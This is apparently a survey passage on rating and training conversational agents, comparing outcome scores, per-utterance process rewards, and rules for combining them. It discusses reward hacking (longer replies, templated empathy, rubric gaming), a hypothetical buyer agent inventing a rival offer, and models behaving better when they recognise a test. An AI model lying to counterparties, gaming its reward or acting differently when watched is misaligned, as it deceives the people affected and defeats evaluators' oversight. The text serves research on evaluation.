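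Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* avoids this problem by having models run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, having made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Over such a short period, ranking by profit mostly rewards spending little, and a model that spent nothing would have ranked first.

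## Training models on ratings of each utterance

If a buyer gets a good price after ten messages, training on that price reinforces all ten, including any that nearly lost the deal. Rating each utterance separately gives the model more precise feedback. It may also train the model on process instead of outcome, depending on what the ratings measure.

### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

The idea comes from work on mathematics problems. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on every step of its written solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school word problems. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and one trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 22.3% wrong.

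The two training methods differed more in the working they produced than in the final answers. Among solutions with the correct answer, 19.8% contained a wrong step after training on final answers, compared with 11.4% after training on worked solutions. However, the raters often disagreed about what counted as wrong. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its working said that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

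*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) did this on a much larger scale with harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct. A solution's score was the product of these probabilities, so one probable mistake gave the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with three steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 would score 0.17.

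The researchers used these scores to pick the best of many attempts at each problem, and the chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time. On newer exam questions, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presented training on steps as a safer method that also improved performance, "at least in the math domain".

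### Why a conversation is different

In mathematics, a wrong step rarely helps anyone reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues found a sign of this when they trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct. Its predictions matched people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. By learning which solutions succeed, the model had also largely learned which steps were sound.

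They didn't expect this to hold everywhere, because manipulating users can raise their reported satisfaction. Bargaining has the same problem. In version B of the bicycle sale, the false sentence about a rival seller probably brings the price down. A rater asked whether that sentence was a good step could reasonably answer no, because it was a lie, or yes, because it worked.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when researchers extend ratings of individual steps from mathematics to agents, they have to estimate an action's value from eventual outcomes. That estimate shows whether a sentence helped produce the outcome, but not whether it was honest.

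Uesato and colleagues also gave a safety argument for process feedback. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction could be rewarded for steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people rate each action on its own merits, before seeing its effects, the assistant gets no extra reward for changing users' preferences. This protection is lost if the ratings depend on those effects.

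### How Sotopia-RL rates an utterance

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ratings of each utterance in role-plays like those in *SOTOPIA*. The method has six steps:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in a set of role-plays.
2. GPT-4o then reads each finished episode and rates how much each of a character's utterances contributed to its goal. This is credit attribution, and it gives each utterance a number A between 0 and 1.
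3. A program multiplies A by G, the character's goal rating for the whole episode, so the utterance's reward is r = G × A.
4. The same procedure gives rewards for relationship and knowledge. The program rescales all three to run from 0 to 1 and averages them.
5. A reward model learns to predict this average from the conversation up to that utterance, without seeing what comes next.
6. Qwen2.5-7B first imitates GPT-4o's conversations. It then writes 16 possible replies at each point in a conversation, and training makes the replies that the reward model scores above average more likely.

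Suppose the buyer in version B speaks three times and gets the bicycle for $210. The judge gives the episode 9 out of 10 for the goal, 3 out of 5 for the relationship and 6 out of 10 for knowledge. For this example, I rescale each reward by dividing it by its maximum.

| What the buyer does | Goal reward | Relationship reward | Knowledge reward | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how old the tyres are | 9 × 1/3 = 3 | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0.43 |
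| Invents a rival offer of $205 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 0.30 |
| Offers $210 in cash today | 9 × 2/3 = 6 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 6 × 0 = 0 | 0.27 |

If the goal were the only reward, the lie would score highest by a wide margin. Averaging the three rewards puts the question about the tyres first, but the lie still scores higher than the honest offer.

### The outcome inside the rating

Now suppose the seller refuses the $210 and the goal rating drops to 2. The goal reward for the same question about the tyres falls from 3 to 0.67, while a process score would stay the same.

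Yu and colleagues told the judge to consider only how critical an utterance was to the result, "not the quality of the utterance itself". The goal and relationship ratings both measure outcomes, and the knowledge rating partly does. The final reward excludes *SOTOPIA*'s ratings for social rules and secrets, which come closest to measuring conduct.

The published formula rescales each reward using the lowest and highest rewards, but it is unclear whether these come from the same episode or from the whole training set. If they come from the same episode, G would cancel out, because multiplying every utterance's reward by the same G, whether 9 or 2, leaves their relative positions unchanged. The episode's outcome would still affect the rating through A, because the judge has read the ending and gives less credit to utterances that got a poor response.

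The reward model removes some of the luck from the scores. It isn't given the end of the current conversation, so it has to learn which kinds of utterance usually precede a good result. A buyer who asks a sensible question of an unusually stubborn seller should still get a decent score. But if inventing rival offers usually brings prices down, the reward model will learn to score that highly too.

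*One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, in which each character gets one reward at the end of each episode, combining all seven *SOTOPIA* ratings. Even so, this reward takes more account of conduct than Sotopia-RL's rating of each utterance, because leaking a secret or breaking a social rule lowers it.

### Which parts of the method matter

Yu and colleagues trained versions of the model with different rewards and tested each on 14 hard tasks, with ten pairs of characters per task. GPT-4o rated how fully each model reached its goal.

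| Reward used in training | Goal completion |
|---|---|
| None (imitation of GPT-4o only) | 6.76 |
| Goal, the same for every utterance | 5.61 |
| Goal, credited to each utterance | 7.21 |
| Relationship, credited to each utterance | 7.24 |
| Knowledge, credited to each utterance | 6.93 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge combined | 7.81 |
| The same three, rated without seeing the rest of the episode | 6.69 |

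Giving every utterance the same goal reward made the model worse than imitation alone, so dividing the credit among utterances helped. Training on relationship ratings alone led to goal scores as high as training on goal ratings did. As with SOTOPIA-π, this may be because being pleasant helps with many of the goals, or because the judge overrates conversations that end warmly.

The last two rows compare ratings made with and without hindsight. Without it, reinforcement learning did not improve the model, which scored slightly below the one that had only imitated GPT-4o. The score rose to 7.81 when the judge knew the result. Hindsight can cause outcome bias when a judge is supposed to rate conduct, but here the judge's job is to trace the result back to the utterances, so knowing the result helps.

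The credit ratings are fairly reliable. When four people rated the utterances in 20 episodes, their ratings correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.93 and with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77.

The score of 7.81 is less reliable than it looks. Changing the weights of the three rewards gave scores of 7.05 to 7.41, and doubling the weight of the goal gave the lowest. Training on the goal alone gave 7.21. It would be strange if extra weight on the goal really made a model worse at reaching it than training on the goal alone, so some of these differences are probably noise between training runs.

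### Crediting utterances by simulated futures

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to hindsight for a different reason. An utterance can create a good opportunity that happens to go unused in the rest of the conversation, and a judge who looks back from the end will give the utterance little credit. Their method estimates what an utterance makes possible by rebuilding the conversation with some utterances left out, simulating how each version would continue, and rating the results.

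They then divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. An utterance's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every order in which the utterances could join the conversation. Suppose simulated conversations average 4 points with neither a question nor an offer, 5 with only the question, 6 with only the offer and 9 with both. The question adds 1 if it joins first and 3 if it joins after the offer, so its value is 2. The offer adds 2 if it joins first and 4 if it joins after the question, so its value is 3. The two values add up to the whole gain of 5 points.

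The resulting model scored 7.18 on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as its partner. Feng and colleagues report this as a 7.5% improvement over Sotopia-RL, using a score of 6.68 for Sotopia-RL. But Yu and colleagues reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in that setting, and 7.39 in another table. The new method is clearly better than Sotopia-RL, about the same or somewhat worse, depending on which figure is right.

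Shapley values would not solve the problem of the invented rival either. If the lie lowers the price in most of the simulated futures, it will have a high Shapley value. Both methods divide credit for the outcome among the utterances, so even a more accurate division would reward a lie that helped reach the goal.

### Did the judge's scores rise more than the skill?

Yu and colleagues conclude that their improvement does not come from reward hacking, which they define as an improvement that appears only with a particular partner or judge, or that people don't see. They tested for it with five partners, five model judges and a group of human raters.

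The model trained on the combined reward scored highest with every partner and every judge. Its lead over the imitation model was 1.48 points with GPT-4o as the partner but only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, a model that had only learned the quirks of one partner or judge would not have come first every time.

The human ratings support the claim less well.

| Training | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating | Correlation between them |
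|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined reward | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o's rating was 0.97 higher with the combined reward than with SOTOPIA-π, the earlier method that trains on whole episodes. People's rating rose about half as much, by 0.48. Crediting the goal to individual utterances accounted for 0.39 of the rise in people's rating and 0.37 of the rise in GPT-4o's.

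GPT-4o's ratings and people's ratings diverged between the goal reward and the combined reward, with GPT-4o's rising by 0.60 and people's by only 0.09. Ratings from the other four model judges rose by 0.56 to 0.90. The agreement among the five model judges is fairly weak evidence, because model judges tend to share mistakes.

The rising correlation favours the method because it means that GPT-4o and the human raters increasingly agreed about which conversations went better, whereas training on whole episodes in the original SOTOPIA-π study had made them agree less. But correlation does not show whether a judge is too generous to everyone. GPT-4o's average score was 1.41 points above the human raters' for the goal reward and 1.92 points above for the combined reward.

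The human ratings are also imprecise, because they cover only 28 conversations per model. If ratings in such conversations have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 0.7, so the true gain from the combined reward could be zero or the full 0.60. GPT-4o's averages match its scores on the full set of 140 conversations, so the two columns may cover different conversations.

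I think the evidence shows that training on ratings of each utterance probably helps, but that the extra benefit of combining three rewards has been shown only in scores from model judges.

### What the combined reward changed in the conversations

The model trained on the combined reward wrote 77 words per utterance, compared with 37 for the imitation model and 52 for the one trained on the goal alone. Yu and colleagues had worried that training would produce short stock replies, so they present the longer utterances as a sign of richer conversation. But several kinds of model judge give higher ratings to longer text, so length could also explain why ratings from model judges rose while ratings from people barely did. Capping every model's utterances at 40 words and rating the conversations again would be a simple way to check.

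The model also became worse at keeping secrets. On the full set of 90 scenarios, its average rating for secrets was −0.61, compared with −0.09 for the imitation model. A critical leak scores −10, so the change is equivalent to about one extra critical leak in every 19 conversations. With other weights for the three rewards, the rating fell as low as −1.31. The reward included nothing about secrets, and a talkative model has more chances to reveal one.

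Inventing a rival is a real lapse in conduct, but the goal score doesn't capture it and it doesn't fit the paper's definition of reward hacking. The paper's safety tests measured toxic text and answers to moral questions, so they would miss it too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may not fully capture manipulative or deceptive behaviour.

### Longer replies

Rewarding conduct itself would avoid some of these problems, but models can learn to game that reward too. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that even in reasoning tasks, a model trained directly on a reward model's step ratings can exploit the reward model's flaws without reasoning any better. A model has more room to do this in conversation, because there is no correct answer to check a reply against.

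The most obvious way for a model to exploit such ratings is to write longer replies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, rewarded each reply for how much it advanced the character's goal. Early in training, the model wrote long replies without any better strategy, so the researchers added a penalty for exceeding a target length. The model trained with the penalty used 647 tokens per turn, including its private reasoning, and scored 7.85 on the hard tasks, compared with 1,617 tokens and 7.56 without the penalty. Three people then compared its conversations with those of other models, preferred it overall, and found no sign of reward hacking.

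In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) show how badly this can go without such a correction. They trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A model judge rewarded it for matching the meaning of the real line and including all of its information. The judge's scores rose steadily throughout training.

Human annotators then compared the model's lines with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The untrained model's line won 36.5% of the time. After training on the judge's scores, the model won no comparisons, because it had become wordy and accommodating and filled its lines with needless affirmations. Training it directly on what people wrote raised its win rate to 47%. The judge was as small as the model it trained, so a stronger judge would probably have done better, but a reward for including information is bound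 to encourage extra words.

### Stock empathy

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes a template for supportive replies. The reply mainly paraphrases the person's problem and validates their feelings, with expressions of sympathy in between, then moves on to other kinds of support. In one study, the template matched 83% to 90% of replies from three models. In a second study, such patterns matched only 6.4% of replies that people wrote.

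As the title suggests, people like these replies, and the template may be fine for someone who reads only one. But a user who gets the same structure every day may start to feel that nobody is listening. Ratings of single replies can't capture this, so training on them would reinforce the template.

Researchers have tried to write rubrics that penalise formulaic empathy. The empathy rubric in *RLVER* (2025) gives 1 out of 5 for generic sympathy such as "I understand". It gives 5 for touching on the user's core values, for example by saying that an event seems to challenge their beliefs about fairness. A model could easily turn that into a template too, and tell every disappointed user that their core beliefs have been challenged.

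*PERM* (2026) makes it harder to score well on warm phrases alone. It combines ratings of how well the reply shows understanding of the person, how well it expresses empathy and how the person would probably receive it, using a harmonic mean, which stays low if any rating is low. For ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the harmonic mean is 0.25. *PERM* also penalises artificially long replies. All three ratings still come from model judges, so a phrase that they all rate highly would still score well.

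### Writing for the checklist

A developer can replace a general rating with a checklist of specific criteria, which seems harder to game. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested such checklists with medical and scientific questions. During training, one model judge marked each criterion as met or not met. Afterwards, a panel of three stronger models marked the same answers.

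With a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, the model increasingly got credit it didn't deserve. Early in training on medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. By the end, it rejected 65%. The judge often accepted an answer that covered only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic. With a much better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

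Better judging didn't fix the flaws in the checklist itself, however. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the checklist. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

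Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this happened because 90% of the checklist's weight went to including something and only about 9% to avoiding something. A model can meet many of the criteria for inclusion by adding facts, headings and standard disclaimers. A checklist for customer service could easily have the same imbalance. An agent might earn points for acknowledging the customer's frustration, apologising and offering an alternative, but lose none for promising a refund that the company won't pay.

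Some models describe their own answers as correct or as meeting the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge can give such answers high scores. In one training run, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the checklist no longer separated them. The researchers regraded answers with a judge that had to quote the supporting text for each criterion. In a negotiation, such a judge would have to quote the sentence in which the buyer considered the seller's needs, and ignore the buyer's claim to want a fair deal for both sides.

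*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to monitor the problem during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family rates the same answers as the training judge, and the researchers track the gap between the two sets of ratings. A widening gap is a warning that the model is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. The stronger judge can be wrong too, and the results for Sotopia-RL suggest including some human ratings, since five model judges can all give higher scores when human raters find no gain.

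### Good behaviour in tests

Even an accurate conduct score can mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, recognised Andon Labs' vending simulation as a test. Suppose a new model lies in fewer test negotiations than its predecessor, but more often writes in its private reasoning that it is being tested. The new model may lie less in general, or only in tests.

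Recognising a test threatens conduct scores more than skill scores, because a model can stop lying immediately but can't suddenly get better at bargaining. Training could make the problem worse. If a model loses points for lying only in role-plays with invented names and tidy private goals, it may learn to be honest only in that kind of conversation.

An evaluator can check whether a model lies less when it recognises a test by running each episode in two versions, one obviously artificial and one built from real messages, with the same chances to lie in both. Suppose a model acting as a buyer invents a rival seller in 2% of the artificial negotiations and 9% of the realistic ones. The 9% is the better estimate of how often it will do this with real sellers, though even that may be too low if the model sometimes recognises the realistic version as a test.

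## Combining the two scores

A company that has an outcome score and a process score for several models still has to pick one. It could average the two scores, or use a gate, which sets the score to zero if a required check fails. It could also set a minimum standard of conduct and rank the models that meet it by outcome, or compare the models on both scores without merging them.

These rules can favour different models. Suppose each version of the bicycle sale shows how a different model usually bargains. The outcome score is the surplus share. The process score is the fraction of three checks the buyer passes: saying nothing false, being courteous, and preparing by looking up similar bicycles or asking about this one's condition. Assume that B asked about the condition and that C and D did not prepare.

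| Version | Outcome | Truthful | Courteous | Prepared | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest bargaining) | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| B (invented rival) | 0.90 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| C (accepts a high first price) | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| D (accepts a low first price) | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.73 | A |
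| Average, three-quarters of the weight on outcome | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.77 | B |
| Gate on all three checks | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Minimum standard (truthful and courteous), then outcome | 0.70 | Excluded | 0.10 | 0.80 | D |
| Both numbers | 0.70 and 1.00 | 0.90 and 0.67 | 0.10 and 0.67 | 0.80 and 0.67 | None |

B has the highest average when outcome has more than 62.5% of the weight. D can't win at any weight, because B has the same process score and a better price. A weighted average of these two scores therefore can't be used to select the best price among buyers that don't lie. Scoring honesty separately would help. With outcome and honesty weighted equally, D wins with 0.90 and A gets 0.85.

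### What an average trades away

*SOTOPIA*'s overall score is the plain average of its seven ratings. If a character's rating for social rules falls by 7 points, its overall score falls by 1, and a 7-point rise in goal completion cancels the loss. A character could therefore do something almost as bad as a serious crime, raise its goal rating from 2 to 9, and end with the same overall score.

The seven ratings do not count equally in practice. Every scale is ten points wide, but some start at −10 and others at −5 or 0, and the models' ratings cover much more of some scales than of others. The ratings that Zhou and colleagues report average 3.31 for GPT-4, the best of their four models, and 1.87 for MPT-30b-chat, the worst. The table shows where that gap comes from.

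| Rating | GPT-4 | MPT-30b-chat | Share of the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 4.10 | 35% |
| Believability | 9.28 | 6.17 | 31% |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 2.11 | 16% |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 0.58 | 13% |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.81 | 0.28 | 5% |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0% |
| Secret | −0.14 | −0.07 | −1% |

Social rules and secrets are two of the seven ratings in the average, but all the models scored similarly on them, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the other five.

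Rescaling each rating so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 would cause the opposite problem. The best and worst averages for social rules differ by only 0.04, which is probably noise, but after rescaling this gap would count as much as 3.52 points of goal completion.

Averaging ranks instead of raw scores avoids the problem of scale, but adding one more model can reverse the order of two others. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by accuracy, response time and length of output on the 57 subjects of a knowledge test, and found that averaging the ranks allowed such reversals in 44 subjects.

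They also tried majority voting among the measures on each pair of models, but this can produce a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues show that voting works when the measures' rankings meet certain conditions, and many of their test cases met one. With just one outcome score and one process score, though, a vote ties whenever the two disagree.

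### How errors build up in a gate

A gate stops a good price from making up for a lie, but it is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a gate has six checks, and each wrongly fails 3% of flawless episodes. If the errors are independent, 0.97⁶, or about 83%, of flawless episodes pass all six checks, so the gate rejects about 17% of them. The rejection rate rises quickly with more checks or a worse judge.

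| Wrong failures per check | Flawless episodes rejected, 6 checks | Flawless episodes rejected, 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 3% | 17% | 46% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% |

Requiring success in several trials makes this worse. If each of six checks wrongly fails 3% of flawless episodes, a flawless agent would pass all four of its trials only 48% of the time. These figures overstate the problem if a judge's mistakes fall mostly on the same few confusing conversations. If all six checks wrongly failed the same episodes, the gate would reject only 3% of flawless episodes. Cao and colleagues found few false alarms when they checked their customer-service gate by hand, so a gate with six checks can work reasonably well.

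A judge's error rates can also depend on which model it is judging. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), four model judges assessed two customer-service agents on 155 τ-bench tasks, and every judge's error rates differed between the two agents. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignores. If a judge wrongly fails one agent on 1% of checks and another on 5%, a gate with six checks would give two flawless agents scores of 94% and 74%.

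A gate can treat some violations as more serious than others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a compromise that divides the criteria into essential and additional ones. The score is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise, it is a weighted sum of all the criteria. In the bicycle example, truthfulness could be essential and preparation additional.

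Another compromise is to multiply only some of the scores. In *FACES*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give emotional support using both a person's words and their appearance. They averaged three scores for how well the model understood the person, then multiplied that average by its scores for support strategy and final reply. They avoided multiplying all five because noise in any one could then distort the reward.

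They tested several rules on the same 1,829 replies, keeping the top quarter under each rule. With a plain average, 11 of the 457 replies kept had a strategy score or final-reply score in the bottom quarter. Their own rule kept no such replies, but neither did the geometric mean or the lowest of the five scores. The improvement is small, and the test favours their rule because it multiplies by the two scores used to define these failures.

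Rules can also conflict. Suppose a user tells a buying agent to mention a rival offer that doesn't exist, while the marketplace forbids false claims. Whatever the agent does, it breaks a rule and scores zero. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) handles such conflicts by ranking the organisation's rules first, the user's preferences second and the task's instructions third. If an organisation requires new code repositories to be private, for example, the agent should keep a new repository private even when the user asks for a public one.

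Levy and colleagues tested three web agents on office tasks, with a gate that counted a task as completed only if the agent followed every applicable rule. The agents completed 24.3% of tasks without the gate and 15.0% with it. The gated rate was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Tasks with more rules may also be harder in other ways, but gated scores from tests with different numbers of rules are still not comparable.

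### Choosing a minimum standard

In the bicycle example, the gate and the minimum standard produce different winners only because the gate also requires preparation. Their more important difference appears over many episodes, because a gate keeps a good price from offsetting a lie in the same negotiation but lets good prices in other negotiations offset it.

Suppose one model lies in 10% of its negotiations and wins an average of 0.80 of the surplus in the rest, while another never lies and wins 0.70. Their gated averages are 0.72 and 0.70, so the model that lies ranks first. A minimum standard that allows lies in at most 1% of negotiations would exclude that model.

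It matters who chooses the 1% limit, because the user of a buying agent gains from a lie that the seller never detects. A developer who asks only its users may therefore set a loose limit. The order of precedence that Levy and colleagues use also leaves out the other party, covering only the organisation, the user and the task. The company that deploys the agent can set the standard for its own business, but a regulator or a marketplace that serves both sides has more reason to protect the seller.

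Checking that a model meets the standard takes a lot of data. If a model tells no lies in 100 negotiations, its true rate of lying could still be about 3%. It would need about 300 negotiations without a lie to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. People would also have to check the judge's flags, because a judge that wrongly flags 3% of honest negotiations would make an honest model seem to break the limit.

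A minimum standard suits a deployment decision because the company has to say yes or no, and some conduct may be unacceptable however good the results are. Levy and colleagues similarly argue that agents should need a high gated score before anyone deploys them. A minimum standard is much worse for measuring ability. A model that lies in 40% of negotiations and one that lies in 1.1% both fail, so a researcher who recorded only passes and failures would miss most of the improvement from the first to the second. The standard also leaves B out of the ranking, even though B may be the most skilful bargainer of the four.

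### Keeping the numbers apart

A gated score also doesn't show why a model failed. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents work with business software, and some tasks forbid particular actions or changes. Agents obeyed all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts at these tasks but met every requirement in only 66.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the failures involved no forbidden action. Someone who saw only the 66.8% might add stricter safeguards when the agents mostly needed to get better at finishing the work.

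One way to compare models without merging their scores is to discard only those that are clearly worse. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, argue that a single ranking hides models' different strengths. They drop a model only if another beats it on every measure. In the bicycle example, C drops out because A beats it on both scores, but D stays because it ties with B on process. The more common definition would remove D, the winner under the minimum standard, because a tie on one measure and a loss on the other is enough.

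*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) uses separate scores to evaluate teams of people and agents. The teams planned trips, wrote the related-work sections of research papers and analysed tables of data. Either side could send a message or change the shared work at any time. The outcome measures are whether the team delivers a result within the step limit and how good the result is.

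The process measures are the person's satisfaction with the collaboration, from 1 to 5, and how evenly the two sides share the initiative. A model labels each message that directs the work or establishes a shared understanding. If the agent writes a fraction p of these messages, the balance of initiative is:

balance = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The balance is 1 if each side writes half of them, 0.72 if the agent writes eight out of ten, and 0 if one side writes them all.

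In the trial with real people, 99 participants worked with an agent based on GPT-4o and completed 50 sessions of each task.

| | Trip plans | Related-work sections | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's rating of the result (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Result preferred to that of an agent working alone | 86% | 66% | 74% |
| Balance of initiative | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |

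People and the agent shared the initiative most evenly on trip plans, but people were most satisfied with data analysis, where the agent did most of the work and they mainly asked new questions. An even balance therefore describes the process and is not necessarily a sign of quality. Averaging it with the other scores would be a mistake, because a more even balance is not always better.

Outcome and process scores also diverged in tests with a simulated person. On trip plans, the basic collaborative agent scored 0.64 for quality with GPT-4-turbo and 0.65 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The balance of initiative was 0.48 with Claude but 0.05 with GPT-4-turbo, where one side did nearly all the directing.

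Even the two outcome measures, plan quality and delivery rate, can rank agents differently. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the collaborative agent's finished trip plans scored higher than those of an agent working alone (0.65 versus 0.58), but it delivered a plan in only 68% of cases, compared with 99%. If an undelivered plan counts as zero, the collaborative agent averages 0.44 and the agent working alone averages 0.57.

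How people and agents take turns can affect satisfaction more than results. Professional travel planners tried two versions of the system, one in which they alternated turns with the agent and one in which either could act at any time. The plans' average rating was only slightly higher in the second version (0.84, up from 0.81), but satisfaction rose from 3.55 to 3.95, and the planners preferred that version 70% of the time.

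### When someone needs one number

When scores are reported separately, the reader has to decide how much each one matters, which can be impractical with many models and measures. Steinle (2025) found in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* that discarding the models that others clearly beat never cut the list of candidates by more than half. Plain averages give a ranking, but Steinle objects that they ignore what the user cares about.

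In Steinle's alternative, a program draws many random sets of weights, finds the model with the highest weighted score under each set, and reports how often each model wins. A user who cares most about one quality can make large weights on it more likely. In the bicycle example, if every split of the weight between outcome and process is equally likely, A wins 62.5% of the time, B wins 37.5%, and C and D never win.

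This gives a clear ranking and shows how much it depends on the weights. But it still relies on weighted averages, so it can't identify D, the best deal among the honest buyers, unless honesty has its own score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which a benchmark keeps several criteria and users choose the weights, so each user gets a single ranking without having to accept the benchmark designer's priorities.

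Training usually needs a single score too, so the rule for combining scores affects what the model learns. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small model on medical questions, scoring its answers by a weighted sum of checklist items. Its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

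Grouping the same checklist items, and counting a group only if the answer met every item in it, recovered about a third of the loss. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that void them brought the doctors' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. The harm also depended on the subject. In general dialogue and creative writing, two model judges that saw no checklist preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one. A sum may do the most damage where one decision matters far more than the rest, as with a medical emergency or a lie about a rival offer.

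A developer can also keep the required checks out of the reward. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) discards a group of answers during training if all of them fail basic requirements, and uses a different score to reward the answers that remain. This worked better than adding the requirements to the reward as a graded score. On a text-revision task, the model trained with the combined reward stopped making revisions.

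Developers can look for such problems before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, mentioning an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the items were grouped, the extra mention no longer raised the reward, but deleting the advice still lowered it by only 0.8.

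The same test would work for a negotiator. A developer could take transcripts of honest negotiations, add an invented rival and a lower price to each one, and recalculate the combined score. If the score goes up, training on it would probably teach the model to lie.
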